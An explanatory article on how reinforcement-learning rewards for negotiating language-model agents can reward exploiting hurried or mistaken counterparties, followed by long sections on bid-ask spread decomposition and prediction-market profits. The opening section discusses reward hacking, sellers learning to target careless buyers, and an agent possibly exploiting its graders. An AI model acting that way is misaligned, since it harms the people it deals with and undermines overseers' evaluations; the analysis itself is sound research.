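# Separating competence from the exploitation of others' errors in the rewards of AI agents

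## What does it mean to earn reward from someone else's mistake?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers now use it to teach language models, the systems behind chatbots, to sell, buy and negotiate. In these tasks, the score depends on both parties. A program that sells at a high price may have made an offer that suited both sides, or the buyer may have been in a hurry and not checked the sum.

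Competence is ability that earns reward even when the other side acts well, or that leaves the parties better off together. Exploitation is gaining from another party's avoidable error, haste, ignorance or urgent need. (This differs from "exploitation" in the reinforcement learning phrase "exploration versus exploitation", where it means repeating an action that has earned reward before.) An agent can show both competence and exploitation in a single deal, which is a large part of why we cannot distinguish them by reward alone.

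### How reward changes an agent

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as an autonomous decision-making entity that interacts with an environment. The agent acts according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has observed so far. In a language model, the policy consists of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an action is usually a stretch of text. The reward is the score, and the return is the total reward from some moment onward, often with later rewards counting for less.

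An agent's environment can contain other people and programs. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a trade, negotiation, game or judgement. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models as sellers against buyers played by other language models, whose parameters stayed fixed. Each dialogue covered a contract with seven to ten terms and lasted at most twelve rounds. If a deal closed, the seller received a reward equal to its own benefit from the contract, from 0 to 1. If no deal closed, it received −0.3. It also lost small amounts for malformed messages and for dragging out the talks. The reward did not include the buyer's benefit. The seller received the buyer's replies as observations, just as a program that controls a boiler receives thermometer readings.

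What the reward then does to the policy is easiest to see in a simple update rule known as REINFORCE. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it in a form that, without the discount on later steps, reads:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k} G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for a small step size. At step k the agent was in situation s_k and took action a_k, and π_θ(a_k | s_k) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in the same situation. It is multiplied by G_k, the return from step k onward. A return of 7 therefore pushes the parameters 3.5 times as hard as a return of 2 towards repeating whatever the agent did, and a negative return pushes them away from it.

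The return G_k is a single number, and no other term in the rule indicates why it was high. If all the reward arrives at the end of a dialogue, every turn gets the same multiplier, whether it was a shrewd proposal or small talk.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. In their bargaining environment, the profit component of the reward was zero both when an agent sensibly walked away from a hopeless negotiation and when it accepted a deal at a loss. In scenarios where no price could suit both sides, the smaller of their two models, playing the seller against an opponent it had not trained with, made deals at a loss in 0.25% of cases before reinforcement learning and 6.50% after it. The larger model did not deteriorate in this way. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the smaller model's decline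 to the reward, which pushed it towards closing deals because a sound refusal earned the same as a foolish acceptance, and closing a deal sometimes earned more.

Better credit assignment, the study of which actions deserve credit for a result, might solve this problem. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods often fail to separate skill from luck. Their simplest test has two branches. On one, the agent's last action determines whether it receives 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss determines the reward regardless of the last action. Their method compares what happened with what would have happened under a different action, holding fixed everything in the episode that the change doesn't affect, and gives no credit to actions that made no difference.

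This helps with luck, but much less with mistakes. The effects of luck tend to cancel over many episodes, whereas a buyer who overpays today will probably overpay tomorrow. A fixed buyer in a training environment is even more dependable, since it never learns from overpaying or switches to another seller. The high price also did cause the high profit, so a method that finds the true causes of reward would fully credit the high price.

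### What a deal creates and what it only moves

In a zero-sum interaction, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Chess is the usual example, with a point for the winner and none for the loser. Trade is normally positive-sum because the buyer values the item more than the seller does, so both can gain.

Economists call the total gain from a deal its surplus. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers*, a buyer is willing to pay 34,000 for something that costs 14,400 to make, so the surplus is 19,600. At a price of 27,200, the buyer keeps 6,800 of it and the seller keeps 12,800. A higher price would shift some of the buyer's share to the seller without changing the total. Any such change is a transfer, in which one party gains exactly what the other loses.

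In Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining game, the buyer has a reservation price b, the most it will pay, and the seller has a reservation price s, the least it will accept. At a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, which add up to b − s. A sale is therefore positive-sum when b exceeds s, but the choice of price is zero-sum. The profit component of the agent's reward is its share of this surplus, so it rises whenever the price moves in the agent's favour.

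When a contract has several terms, both parties can gain by trading concessions. Suppose a seller cares mostly about the delivery date and a buyer mostly about the warranty. If each concedes the term that matters less to it, both do better than if they had compromised halfway on each term. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. Tabacof and Joglekar count it as half of a negotiator's skill, the other half being the ability to claim a share of a fixed total. They report the two parties' combined benefit alongside the seller's score, but the training reward includes only the seller's benefit, which can grow through logrolling or through claiming a larger share.

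### Two sellers

Suppose an item costs either seller 6 and is worth 10 to every buyer. Seller A always charges 8. Seller B charges careful buyers 7.80 and hurried buyers 13, and the hurried buyers accept because they do not check whether the item is worth the price.

| Sale | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any buyer | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| B, careful buyer | 7.80 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
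| B, hurried buyer | 13.00 | 7.00 | −3.00 | 4.00 |

With equal numbers of careful and hurried buyers, A averages 2 per sale and B averages 4.40. Ranked by profit, B is more than twice as good. But each sale creates a surplus of 4, whether A or B makes it. B's average is larger than that surplus, which would be impossible if every buyer refused deals that left them worse off. The extra comes from the hurried buyers, who each lose 3.

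When all buyers are careful, the order reverses, with A earning 2 and B earning 1.80. B earns as much as A when one buyer in 26 is hurried, and more than A when the share is larger. A developer could therefore test both sellers on a group in which 95% of buyers are careful and still find that B earns more.

Both of the bargaining studies above use a variant of the update rule that runs several attempts at the same scenario and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others. If the agent meets the hurried buyer in training and tries a price of 8 in one attempt and 13 in another, the returns are 2 and 7, and their average is 4.50. The price of 13 becomes more likely because its return is 2.50 above the average. The price of 8 becomes less likely because its return is 2.50 below the average, although it made a profit and left the buyer better off. If anything in the conversation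 shows that a buyer is hurried, perhaps a mention of a deadline, the policy can learn to respond to that sign with the higher price, because the update rule will reinforce that response in the same way.

If the hurried buyer had paid the careful buyer's price, B would have made 1.80 on the sale instead of 7, so haste accounts for 5.20 of that profit. Averaged over all of B's sales, haste accounts for 2.60 of the 4.40 profit per sale. We can calculate this because the example specifies who was hurried, what a careful buyer would have paid, and what the item was worth. Ordinary accounts record only the prices. Suppose another buyer pays 13 because she needs the item tonight, when it is worth 15 to her. She gains 2 from the deal, but B's accounts would not distinguish her purchase from the hurried buyer's mistake. Market researchers face a similar difficulty when they split a trader's profit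 into its sources.

Prices just below 10 are a grey area. Suppose B charges hurried buyers 9.50. They still gain 0.50 each, so nobody loses by the sale, but they pay 1.70 more than they would have with a little care. Philosophers disagree about whether such a buyer is exploited in the moral sense. A 1974 definition, collected in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, requires that the exploited party lose. The current entry treats it as an open question whether the unfairness lies in the procedure, the substance of the deal, or both. The descriptive sense, gaining from avoidable haste, covers the price of 9.50 as well as the price of 13. Applying it requires comparing the price with what a careful buyer would have paid, but not judging whether the sale is fair.

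This milder kind of error is probably more common among capable programs. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between five leading models, models accepted a price that left them worse off in fewer than 1% of the negotiations in which a good deal existed. Weak buyers instead conceded quickly, revealed how much they were willing to pay, and left most of the surplus to the seller.

### Why the difference matters for alignment

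AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In reinforcement learning, designers express that intention through the reward, and a reward for profit is usually meant as a proxy for something else, such as skill at selling. Seller B shows that profit can be a poor measure of that skill. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes reward hacking as achieving the specified reward without performing the task that the reward was meant to encourage. Whether B did this depends on what the developer wanted. If the developer wanted money from any source, B did what was asked. If the developer wanted a seller that could do well with anyone, B is slightly worse than A, and the reward doesn't show it.

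The worry is about what the agent learns in training. An agent that has learned to price well or to find good trades should still do well with careful counterparties. An agent that has learned to pick out people who make mistakes does well only where there are such people, and it does well by harming them. It can do this without malice or false statements, since B's prices are in plain view. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned, so there is already some evidence for the concern.

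Developers already train agents this way and often report the results as a single figure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that, after training on economic reward, extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger models did. That figure could reflect competence, exploitation, or both. The model also coped with stronger counterparties it had never encountered, which is better evidence of competence because stronger counterparties presumably make fewer mistakes.

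Tabacof and Joglekar trained one version of their smallest seller with an unusually large step size, and its average score was 0.050 higher than the untrained model's. Most of the gain came against the one of their two test buyers that belonged to the same model family as the training buyers. The seller's scores against the two test buyers differed by 0.175, compared with 0.032 to 0.079 for the other versions of that seller. One run, with one test buyer per family, is not enough to show that the seller had found a weakness in that family, but it does show that an average can rise while the improvement is largely confined to one kind of opponent. Bergemann and colleagues, who trained against a single fixed opponent, say that a more varied set would test for "general strategic competence rather than exploitation of a particular counterpart's behavioral profile".

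It is hard to tell from records that show little more than prices how much of an agent's reward would remain if its counterparties stopped making mistakes. Spotting a mistake can itself take ability, so it is not obvious that a trainer should refuse to reward it. But an agent that learns to look for hurried buyers may also look for hurried people elsewhere, including among those who grade its work.

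## How do market researchers split a trader's profit into its sources?

Seller B's accounts show what each buyer paid but not why. Stock exchanges record the price of each trade and also the offers that stood just before and just after it. Financial economists use those offers to estimate who gained from the trade and how. The method is based on one line of algebra, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the results.

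### The order book and the midpoint

An order book is an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy or sell a share. The bid is the highest price anyone on the list will pay, and the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept. If the bid is 9.95 and the ask is 10.05, the midpoint is 10.00. Researchers usually use the midpoint as an estimate of what the share is worth at that moment.

A maker posts an offer and waits. A taker accepts a posted offer and so trades at once. Bessembinder and Venkataraman (2009), in *Bid-Ask Spreads*, trace this arrangement to the fact that buyers and sellers do not arrive at the same time. Makers, who may be professional dealers or ordinary investors, stand ready to trade, and they charge for this by buying at a lower price (the bid) and selling at a higher one (the ask). If the midpoint between the two is 10.00, a taker who buys at 10.05 pays an effective half-spread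 of 0.05 ("half" because buying and then selling again would cost the taker that amount twice).

To split the 0.05, a researcher looks at the midpoint again some time after the trade. Let P be the price of the trade, M the midpoint when it happened and M′ the later midpoint. Let D be 1 if the taker bought and −1 if the taker sold. Adding and subtracting M′ gives:

$$\underbrace{D(P - M)}_{\text{effective half-spread}} = \underbrace{D(M' - M)}_{\text{price impact}} + \underbrace{D(P - M')}_{\text{realised half-spread}}$$

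Price impact is how far the midpoint moved in the direction of the trade. The realised half-spread is what the maker keeps, if we value the share at the later midpoint. The taker has lost exactly that amount by the same valuation, so it is a transfer. Here are three possible sequels to the purchase at 10.05:

| Later midpoint | Effective half-spread | Price impact | Realised half-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
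| 10.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 9.98 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

If the midpoint rises to 10.03, this suggests that the taker knew something the market had not yet absorbed. The taker still loses 0.02 to the maker, because it paid 0.05 above the midpoint for a share that rose by only 0.03. If the midpoint falls to 9.98, there is no sign that the taker knew anything. It may have been in a hurry, and in hindsight it would have done better to wait. The maker keeps 0.07. The taker comes out ahead only in the case where the midpoint rises to 10.08.

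A single trade is weak evidence for any of this, since the midpoint also moves for reasons unrelated to the trade. Researchers average over thousands of trades so that those movements mostly cancel. Data can refute the interpretation of price impact as the taker's information and the remainder as the maker's earnings, but not the equation itself, which holds for any choice of later midpoint.

### Why makers need uninformed customers

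That reading comes from two papers published in 1985. The first, Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, describes a market maker with no running costs and so much competition that it expects zero profit on every trade. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time. Some know more than the maker about what the share is worth, while others want to trade for private reasons, such as a promotion, unemployment or illness. Glosten and Milgrom showed that even this maker must set its ask above its bid, because a customer who agrees to its price may know that the price is wrong.

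Suppose a share will be worth either 9 or 11, with equal odds. One customer in ten knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 11, the informed customers and half of the others buy, so 55% of customers are buyers, compared with 45% if it is worth 9. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth 11 from 50% to 55%, and the share's expected value from 10.00 to 10.10. The market maker breaks even by selling at 10.10 and, by the same reasoning, buying at 9.90.

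At these prices, informed customers gain 0.90 each, while uninformed customers lose an average of 0.10 each. There are nine uninformed customers for every informed one, so total gains equal total losses, and the market maker passes money from one group to the other without keeping any. According to an early statement of the idea, quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), a wider spread helps the maker by reducing its losses to informed customers and increasing its takings from everyone else.

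The maker can widen the spread only so far, because uninformed customers may decide that trading is no longer worth it. Glosten and Milgrom found that if informed customers are too numerous, or know too much, there may be no pair of prices that lets the maker break even. Trading then stops until the informed customers leave or their information gets out some other way. Informed customers can profit only if enough people will trade at a loss.

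Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, made that dependence exact. In Kyle's model, one insider knows the share's eventual value v, and noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Makers see only the sum of all the orders. They set the price at their best estimate of v given that sum, which leaves them with zero profit on average. In the version with a single round of trading, the price works out as p₀ + λ(x + u), where p₀ is the value that makers expected beforehand, x is the insider's order, u is the noise traders' combined order, and λ is how far each extra share ordered moves the price. Since u averages zero, the insider expects to earn

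$$(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$$

which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. A bigger order would push the price too far against the insider. Solving for the λ that makes the makers' estimates correct, and averaging over all the values that v might take, gives

$$E[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value, a measure of how much there is to know, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If noise traders double their orders, the insider's profit doubles, although the insider knows no more than before. If they do not trade, the profit is zero. Kyle describes noise traders as "camouflage which enables the insider to make profits at their expense".

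The multiplication makes it hard to divide the insider's reward into a part due to ability and a part due to other people's weakness. Kyle's insider would earn nothing if either the information or the noise traders were missing. Seller B's profit could be divided, because B would still have earned something if every buyer had been careful.

### Measuring the parts

Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, tried to measure how much of the spread on the New York Stock Exchange was due to informed trading. They had a record of the price and size of every trade, but not of whether the taker had bought or sold. They got round this by using a difference in how the parts of the spread affect later prices. The part that covers the maker's running costs moves the price up when a taker buys and back down when a taker sells, while the part due to information has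 a lasting effect on the price. They let the lasting part grow with trade size, because people with valuable information have reason to trade a lot of shares before it goes out of date.

The temporary part averaged 2.42 cents a share across 20 stocks, with 800 successive prices for each from December 1981. The lasting part, which reflects information, averaged 1.33 cents a share for every thousand shares in the trade. Buying and reselling 1,000 shares therefore cost about 7.5 cents a share, about 35% of it due to information. For 10,000 shares, the cost was about 31 cents a share, about 85% of it due to information.

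Glosten and Harris then checked whether the lasting part reflected inside information. If so, it should be larger in companies where insiders own more of the shares and smaller in companies with many outside shareholders. Across 250 stocks, both relations had the expected direction, but only the one with outside shareholders was statistically significant, and only at the 5% level. These results give the interpretation limited support.

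Huang and Stoll (1996), in *Dealer versus auction markets*, used the split to examine why trading cost twice as much in a sample of NASDAQ stocks as in a matched sample on the New York exchange. The realised spread, which they treat as the revenue of those who supply immediate trading, was also twice as large on NASDAQ, so the extra cost went to the market makers. They found no difference in losses to informed traders that would have explained the higher cost.

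These are averages over everyone who traded. To judge one trader, a researcher has to follow that trader across trades, and exchanges rarely publish names. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, publishes a persistent pseudonymous address with every order. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, scored 2,314 of its accounts by how far the midpoint moved in their direction within ten seconds after they took an offer. Accounts that scored highly from 1 to 10 July 2026 tended to score highly again over the next ten days. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 the same order.

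Most of the price impact came from a small group. Within ten seconds of orders from the top tenth of accounts, the midpoint moved 2.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the direction of those orders, and much of that movement remained after five minutes. For the bottom 80% of accounts, the movement stayed near zero. Luck is unlikely to explain a ranking that lasts. But Zhai does not claim that the top accounts had private information, and notes that repeated orders in the same direction could also keep a price up.

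### Forecasters and makers on one exchange

Price impact concerns a single trade, but a trader's profit requires at least one purchase and one sale. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders*, related the profit on such pairs to two possible sources. They had every order-book event for five stocks on one exchange from 22 to 26 November 2010, including the parties to each trade and whether an institution was trading for itself or for a client. They used only the trades that institutions made for themselves, and matched each purchase with a later sale of the same shares, or each sale with a later purchase, first-in, first-out. They kept the pairs that began and ended within one day's continuous trading.

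The first possible source is forecasting ability. Hao and colleagues measured it as the correlation between a trader's net spending on a stock in one interval and the change in the stock's average price in the next. They calculated this correlation for 26 interval lengths, from one second to thirty minutes, and assigned each pair of trades the trader's correlation at a length that suited the time between them. The second possible source is making, which they measured by counting how many of the two trades were passive, meaning that the trader had posted an offer and someone else took it.

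They then estimated how profit varied with each source, holding fixed the other source, the trader, the stock, the spread, the position size and several other variables. An increase of one standard deviation in forecasting ability was associated with 1.02 to 1.19 more currency units of profit per pair. Compared with pairs that had no passive trades, pairs with one earned 1.28 to 1.31 units more, and pairs with two earned 5.08 to 5.13 units more.

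Those differences are large, given that the average pair made almost nothing (0.04 units, with a standard error of 0.08), but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The link with forecasting was negative in one of the five stocks and close to zero in another. All the variables together explained about 7.8% of the variation in profit. Hao and colleagues did not know what shares each trader held at the start of the week, so they repeated the matching under six assumptions and pooled the results. A single trade can therefore appear in several of the 300,275 observations, which probably makes the estimates less precise than their standard errors imply.

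Hao and colleagues also say that the differences are not causal effects. For passive trades, one reason is that pairs with two of them are partly the ones that went well. A market maker who has bought passively hopes to sell passively too, but if the price drops first, the maker may give up and sell at whatever bid is left. That pair then counts as having one passive trade instead of two. Earlier research they cite found that high-frequency firms' posted offers lost money before the exchange's rebates, and made money in large stocks only after them.

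The forecasting ability does seem to be real. Hao and colleagues used the first two days to pick out the traders whose purchases had preceded price rises, roughly a tenth of the total, and then looked at those traders' combined orders over the last three days. In all five stocks, those orders still predicted price changes at intervals from 12 seconds to 2 minutes. In the two most heavily traded stocks, the other traders on balance bought before falls and sold before rises, at intervals up to 2 minutes.

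A correlation between one group's orders and the next price change does not establish whether the people on the other side could have done better. Some of the forecasters may have profited from the others' mistakes. But a maker whose bids fill while the price is dropping shows the same pattern as someone who foolishly buys at that time, and makers accept such losses as a cost of doing business.

### Profit from stale prices

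A taker can also gain by being quick. Suppose that public news makes the share worth 10.08, but the maker has not yet withdrawn its offer to sell at 10.05, which is now stale. The first taker to accept the offer gains 0.03, even though it has no better idea of the share's value than anyone else. Once the maker updates its prices, the midpoint is 10.08, so the trade has a price impact of 0.08 and a loss to the maker of 0.03, as shown in the last row of the table above.

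A taker who had spent a month studying the company and bought at the same price would have produced identical figures. Price impact therefore doesn't distinguish knowing more from arriving sooner. To separate them, a researcher would need to see the orders that came too late, which a list of completed trades omits. If several traders tried to take the same offer within a moment of each other, that suggests the winner was faster rather than better informed.

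Conrad and Wahal (2020) conclude, on good evidence, that makers' profits are sensitive to speed. In *The term structure of liquidity provision*, they measured both parts of the spread at a range of delays after each trade in all US common stocks from 2010 to 2017. The price impact grew and the realised spread shrank as the delay lengthened. Most of the price impact arrived within 15 seconds in large companies' stocks and within 60 seconds in small companies'. A maker who can resell almost immediately therefore keeps more of the spread than one who takes a minute. These measurements do not isolate what takers earn from stale offers.

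Picking off a stale offer is exploitation if the maker could have withdrawn it in time. A maker who forgot about the offer made an avoidable error, but one who had the best equipment available and lost the race to withdraw it by a tiny fraction of a second probably did not.

### How far to trust the split

Conrad and Wahal's results also expose a weakness in the method, since its answer depends on how long after the trade the midpoint is measured. Suppose that the midpoint in the first example stood at 10.03 after fifteen seconds and at 9.98 after five minutes. The taker would look informed at the shorter delay and hasty at the longer one, even though the trade is the same. Bessembinder and Venkataraman explain that if the delay is too short, the market has not finished reacting, and if it is too long, unrelated news swamps the effect of the trade.

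Researchers have no theory to guide their choice of delay. The studies that Bessembinder and Venkataraman survey used delays from five minutes to a day, and as of 2009 the American rule on reporting trading costs used five minutes. Bessembinder and Venkataraman cite one finding that the choice makes little difference to the realised spread in large samples. Conrad and Wahal's more recent data contradict that, at least for delays of seconds and minutes.

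The midpoint can also differ from what a share is worth. *Overestimated effective spreads* (Hagströmer, 2017) gives an example in which a share is worth 10.0025, but the exchange allows only whole cents, so the best offers are 10.00 and 10.01. Selling costs a taker 0.25 cents and buying costs 0.75 cents, but measured from the midpoint, each costs 0.5 cents. These errors would cancel if takers bought and sold equally often, but takers prefer the cheaper side. Hagströmer found that 76% of trades in large American stocks took place on the cheaper side when the offers were about this lopsided. At that rate, the true average cost in the example is 0.37 cents, which the midpoint overstates by about a third.

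The later *Bias in the effective bid-ask spread* (Hagströmer, 2021) estimates the overstatement at 13% to 18% on average across the large companies in the S&P 500, and at up to 97% for low-priced shares. This kind of error hides competence, because a taker who waits for the cheaper side appears to pay as much as one who never checks. Some markets avoid the problem because each contract eventually pays out a known amount, as in the prediction markets studied in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026).

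Even with a perfect measure of value, the realised half-spread would not be pure profit. The 0.07 that the maker kept in the second example has to help cover the cost of processing orders and the risk of holding shares that the maker did not choose and whose price may fall. The taker also benefited from trading immediately. That may be worth 0.05 a share to someone who must sell today, and nothing to someone who could easily have posted an offer and waited an hour. An order book does not distinguish the two, any more than seller B's accounts did, so it cannot show whether the maker exploited either of them.

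## What do prediction markets show about who profits from whose errors?

Deciding what a share was worth is the hardest step in splitting a trader's profit. Prediction markets mostly remove this step because traders buy and sell contracts whose value is settled by a future event, such as whether monthly inflation exceeds 0.3%. A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO contract does the reverse. Once the outcome is known, a researcher can score every trade against it without choosing a later midpoint price.

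The price of a YES contract is between $0 and $1, and traders read it as a probability. If one person buys YES at $0.60 and another buys NO at $0.40, they put up $1 between them, and whoever is right collects it. The trade is therefore zero-sum before fees, but that doesn't explain why the loser lost.

Most of the evidence comes from two exchanges. Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows every account's trades under a pseudonymous address. Kalshi, licensed by US regulators, doesn't identify accounts but records which side of each trade was the taker. According to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), researchers need the blockchain records to identify the taker on Polymarket, because inferring it from the public order-book feed works no better than chance.

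The outcome shows whether the event happened, but not how likely it was. A contract that sold for $0.60 and paid $1 may have been fairly priced, so these studies still have to average over many trades. Traders can also sometimes influence the outcome. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, describes research that found anomalies in bitcoin trading just as Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settled. The researchers attributed these anomalies to price manipulation.

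### Being right and paying a good price

In a 2026 paper, Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, split traders' returns on Polymarket into a directional part, which reflects whether the trader picked the right side, and an execution part, which reflects whether the price was good. In an example from the paper, given in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, one buyer pays $0.50 for a contract and another later pays $0.85 for the same contract. If it pays out, the first gains $0.50 and the second gains $0.15, although both picked the right side.

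The arithmetic for a larger number of purchases is just as simple. If a trader buys one contract at a time and holds each until it settles, then

$$\text{average profit per contract} = w - \bar{p}$$

where w is the share of contracts that paid out and p̄ is the average price paid. A buyer who is right 55% of the time makes 5 cents per contract at $0.50 and loses 30 cents at $0.85.

Della Vedova applied the split to 222 million trades made between November 2022 and February 2026. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Accuracy and execution were almost unrelated among human traders, sharing less than 1% of their variation. On average, automated traders entered a contract more than eight days before it settled, and casual traders about three days before. Quantpedia attributes roughly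 70% of the automated traders' advantage to this timing and the rest to earning the spread and placing orders better.

These results are less paradoxical than they sound, because traders can be right often without knowing much. If prices are roughly accurate, anyone can be right 90% of the time by buying contracts at $0.90, but they will roughly break even. People who buy late, when the news is out and the likely winner is expensive, will have a high success rate for the same reason. The retail traders' 51.3% is therefore weak evidence that they were better forecasters. Buying a contract at $0.50 that will soon cost $0.85, on the other hand, may take considerable forecasting ability, but the split would count that ability as execution.

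Della Vedova also found that no type of trader was right more often than prices implied. But by the equation above, if we count each contract equally, a group that makes money must have won more often than implied by the prices it paid. Della Vedova must therefore have used a different weighting or a different set of prices.

The label "automated" is also inferred from how much an account traded. LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, lists the paper's categories, which define a bot as any account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. By that definition, 73,935 of about two million accounts were bots. People who lose money tend to give up, so accounts that reach 1,000 trades may be partly selected for success. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, applied the same definition to accounts active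 since the start of 2025 and found that bots made a combined profit of $131 million. Most of that profit went to 823 accounts, and most bots lost money.

### The choice of a fair price

To say that someone paid a bad price, a researcher needs a fair price to compare it with. If V is what the contract finally paid, P is the price the trader paid and F is the fair price, then

$$V - P = \underbrace{(V - F)}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{(F - P)}_{\text{execution}}$$

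Like the spread identity for shares, this split holds for any choice of F. If F is $0.50, the buyer who paid $0.85 gained $0.50 on direction and lost $0.35 on execution. If F is the market price at the moment of purchase, the same buyer's execution result is zero, since the lower price was no longer available to anyone buying at that point.

A common benchmark for execution is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in a contract, weighted by trade size. Della Vedova found that using VWAP creates a spurious negative correlation between accuracy and execution, and makes good execution look only a fifth as persistent as it is.

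Suppose that half the trading in a YES contract took place at $0.50, before some news, and half at $0.90, after it, and that the contract then paid $1. The VWAP was $0.70 for YES and $0.30 for NO. By that benchmark, someone who bought YES at $0.90 seems to have overpaid by 20 cents, while someone who bought NO at $0.10 at the same moment seems to have saved 20 cents. Both accepted the going price, but because the benchmark includes prices from before the news, the buyer who was right appears to have traded worse than the one who was wrong.

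Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million option contracts from CBOE, a Chicago exchange. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price, called the strike, until a set date. Accuracy and execution were again nearly unrelated, this time because of how market makers priced the risk of trading with informed customers, not because of late entry. But more accurate traders made more money. Della Vedova's explanation is that option traders can use what they know in several ways, since they choose a direction, a strike and an expiry date, whereas prediction-market traders can only choose which side to buy. The finding that accurate traders lose while inaccurate ones profit may therefore be specific to yes-or-no contracts.

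### How a poor forecaster can profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain mathematically why accuracy and profit can come apart. Let q be the market price, p a trader's forecast and p* the true probability. Suppose the trader buys 2(p − q) contracts, so that the bet grows with the disagreement. (A negative number means selling.) For a single yes-or-no contract, and leaving out fees and the trader's own effect on the price, the expected profit is

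$$2(p-q)(p^*-q) = \underbrace{(q-p^*)^2 - (p-p^*)^2}_{\text{accuracy advantage}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The accuracy advantage is the market's squared error minus the trader's. Disagreement can't be negative, so a trader who bets in this way and is more accurate than the market should make money. But a less accurate trader can make money too. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the market puts the chance of an event at 50%, the trader puts it at 90%, and the true figure is 60%. The trader's estimate is three times as far from the true figure as the market's. The trader buys 0.8 contracts and expects to make 8 cents, which is the sum of the accuracy advantage (−0.08) and the disagreement (0.16).

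The left-hand side of the equation is the size of the bet multiplied by the market's error. The trader in the example was badly wrong about how much too low the price was, but knowing that it was too low was enough to make the expected profit positive. If the price had been right, the expected profit would have been zero whatever the trader believed.

An accurate trader who bets badly can also lose money. Gu and colleagues describe a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the market on an event with three possible outcomes. The forecaster sizes bets by the Kelly criterion, a standard rule that treats the bettor's own forecast as correct, and loses 28 cents per dollar staked. They also cite a leaderboard on which AI systems trade on their own forecasts. Several forecast better than the market, and all of them lost money.

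A trader's profit depends on the market's error, so the same forecaster's predictions can earn very different amounts in different markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what a trader would have earned in US elections by believing a given forecaster. Someone who believed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have made 5 cents per dollar in Senate races, where forecasts and market prices largely agreed, and 58 cents per dollar betting against Kalshi's prices in House districts. Someone who used Polymarket's prices as forecasts and traded on Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar in the national presidential contest and lost money in the governors' races. The 73 cents could easily be luck, since a national contest has only one result, but a trader could have earned it with no forecasting ability, just by having access to another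 exchange's prices.

### Winners and losers on Polymarket

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept offers already posted. As in Della Vedova's account, the winners got better prices.

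Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports that an earlier version of the study found that a trader who only posts offers is nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepts them. Contracts bought by the top 2% of traders eventually paid an average of 8 to 15 cents more than they cost, while those bought by the worst traders paid about 15 cents less. Edelstein concludes that the successful traders are good at picking contracts that pay off.

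Della Vedova might have attributed the same 8 to 15 cents to good execution. The figure is the average of V − P, or profit per contract, and it will be high both for someone who foresees events and for someone who gets low prices on events that everyone foresees. Edelstein and Della Vedova interpret much the same evidence in opposite ways, and we can't tell from this figure which of them is right.

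Akey and colleagues did try to isolate one cost of poor execution, the cost of accepting posted offers. About one loser in five would have made a profit without it, according to an essay on their work, also called *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026). These traders were right about events, on balance, but still lost money. The team's published data, documented in *Polymarket Users* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), use a fixed allowance of half a cent per contract for this cost. A trader whose loss becomes a profit after such a small correction was close to breaking even. The other four-fifths would have lost money even without this cost, which suggests that impatience at the moment of trading is not most losers' main problem.

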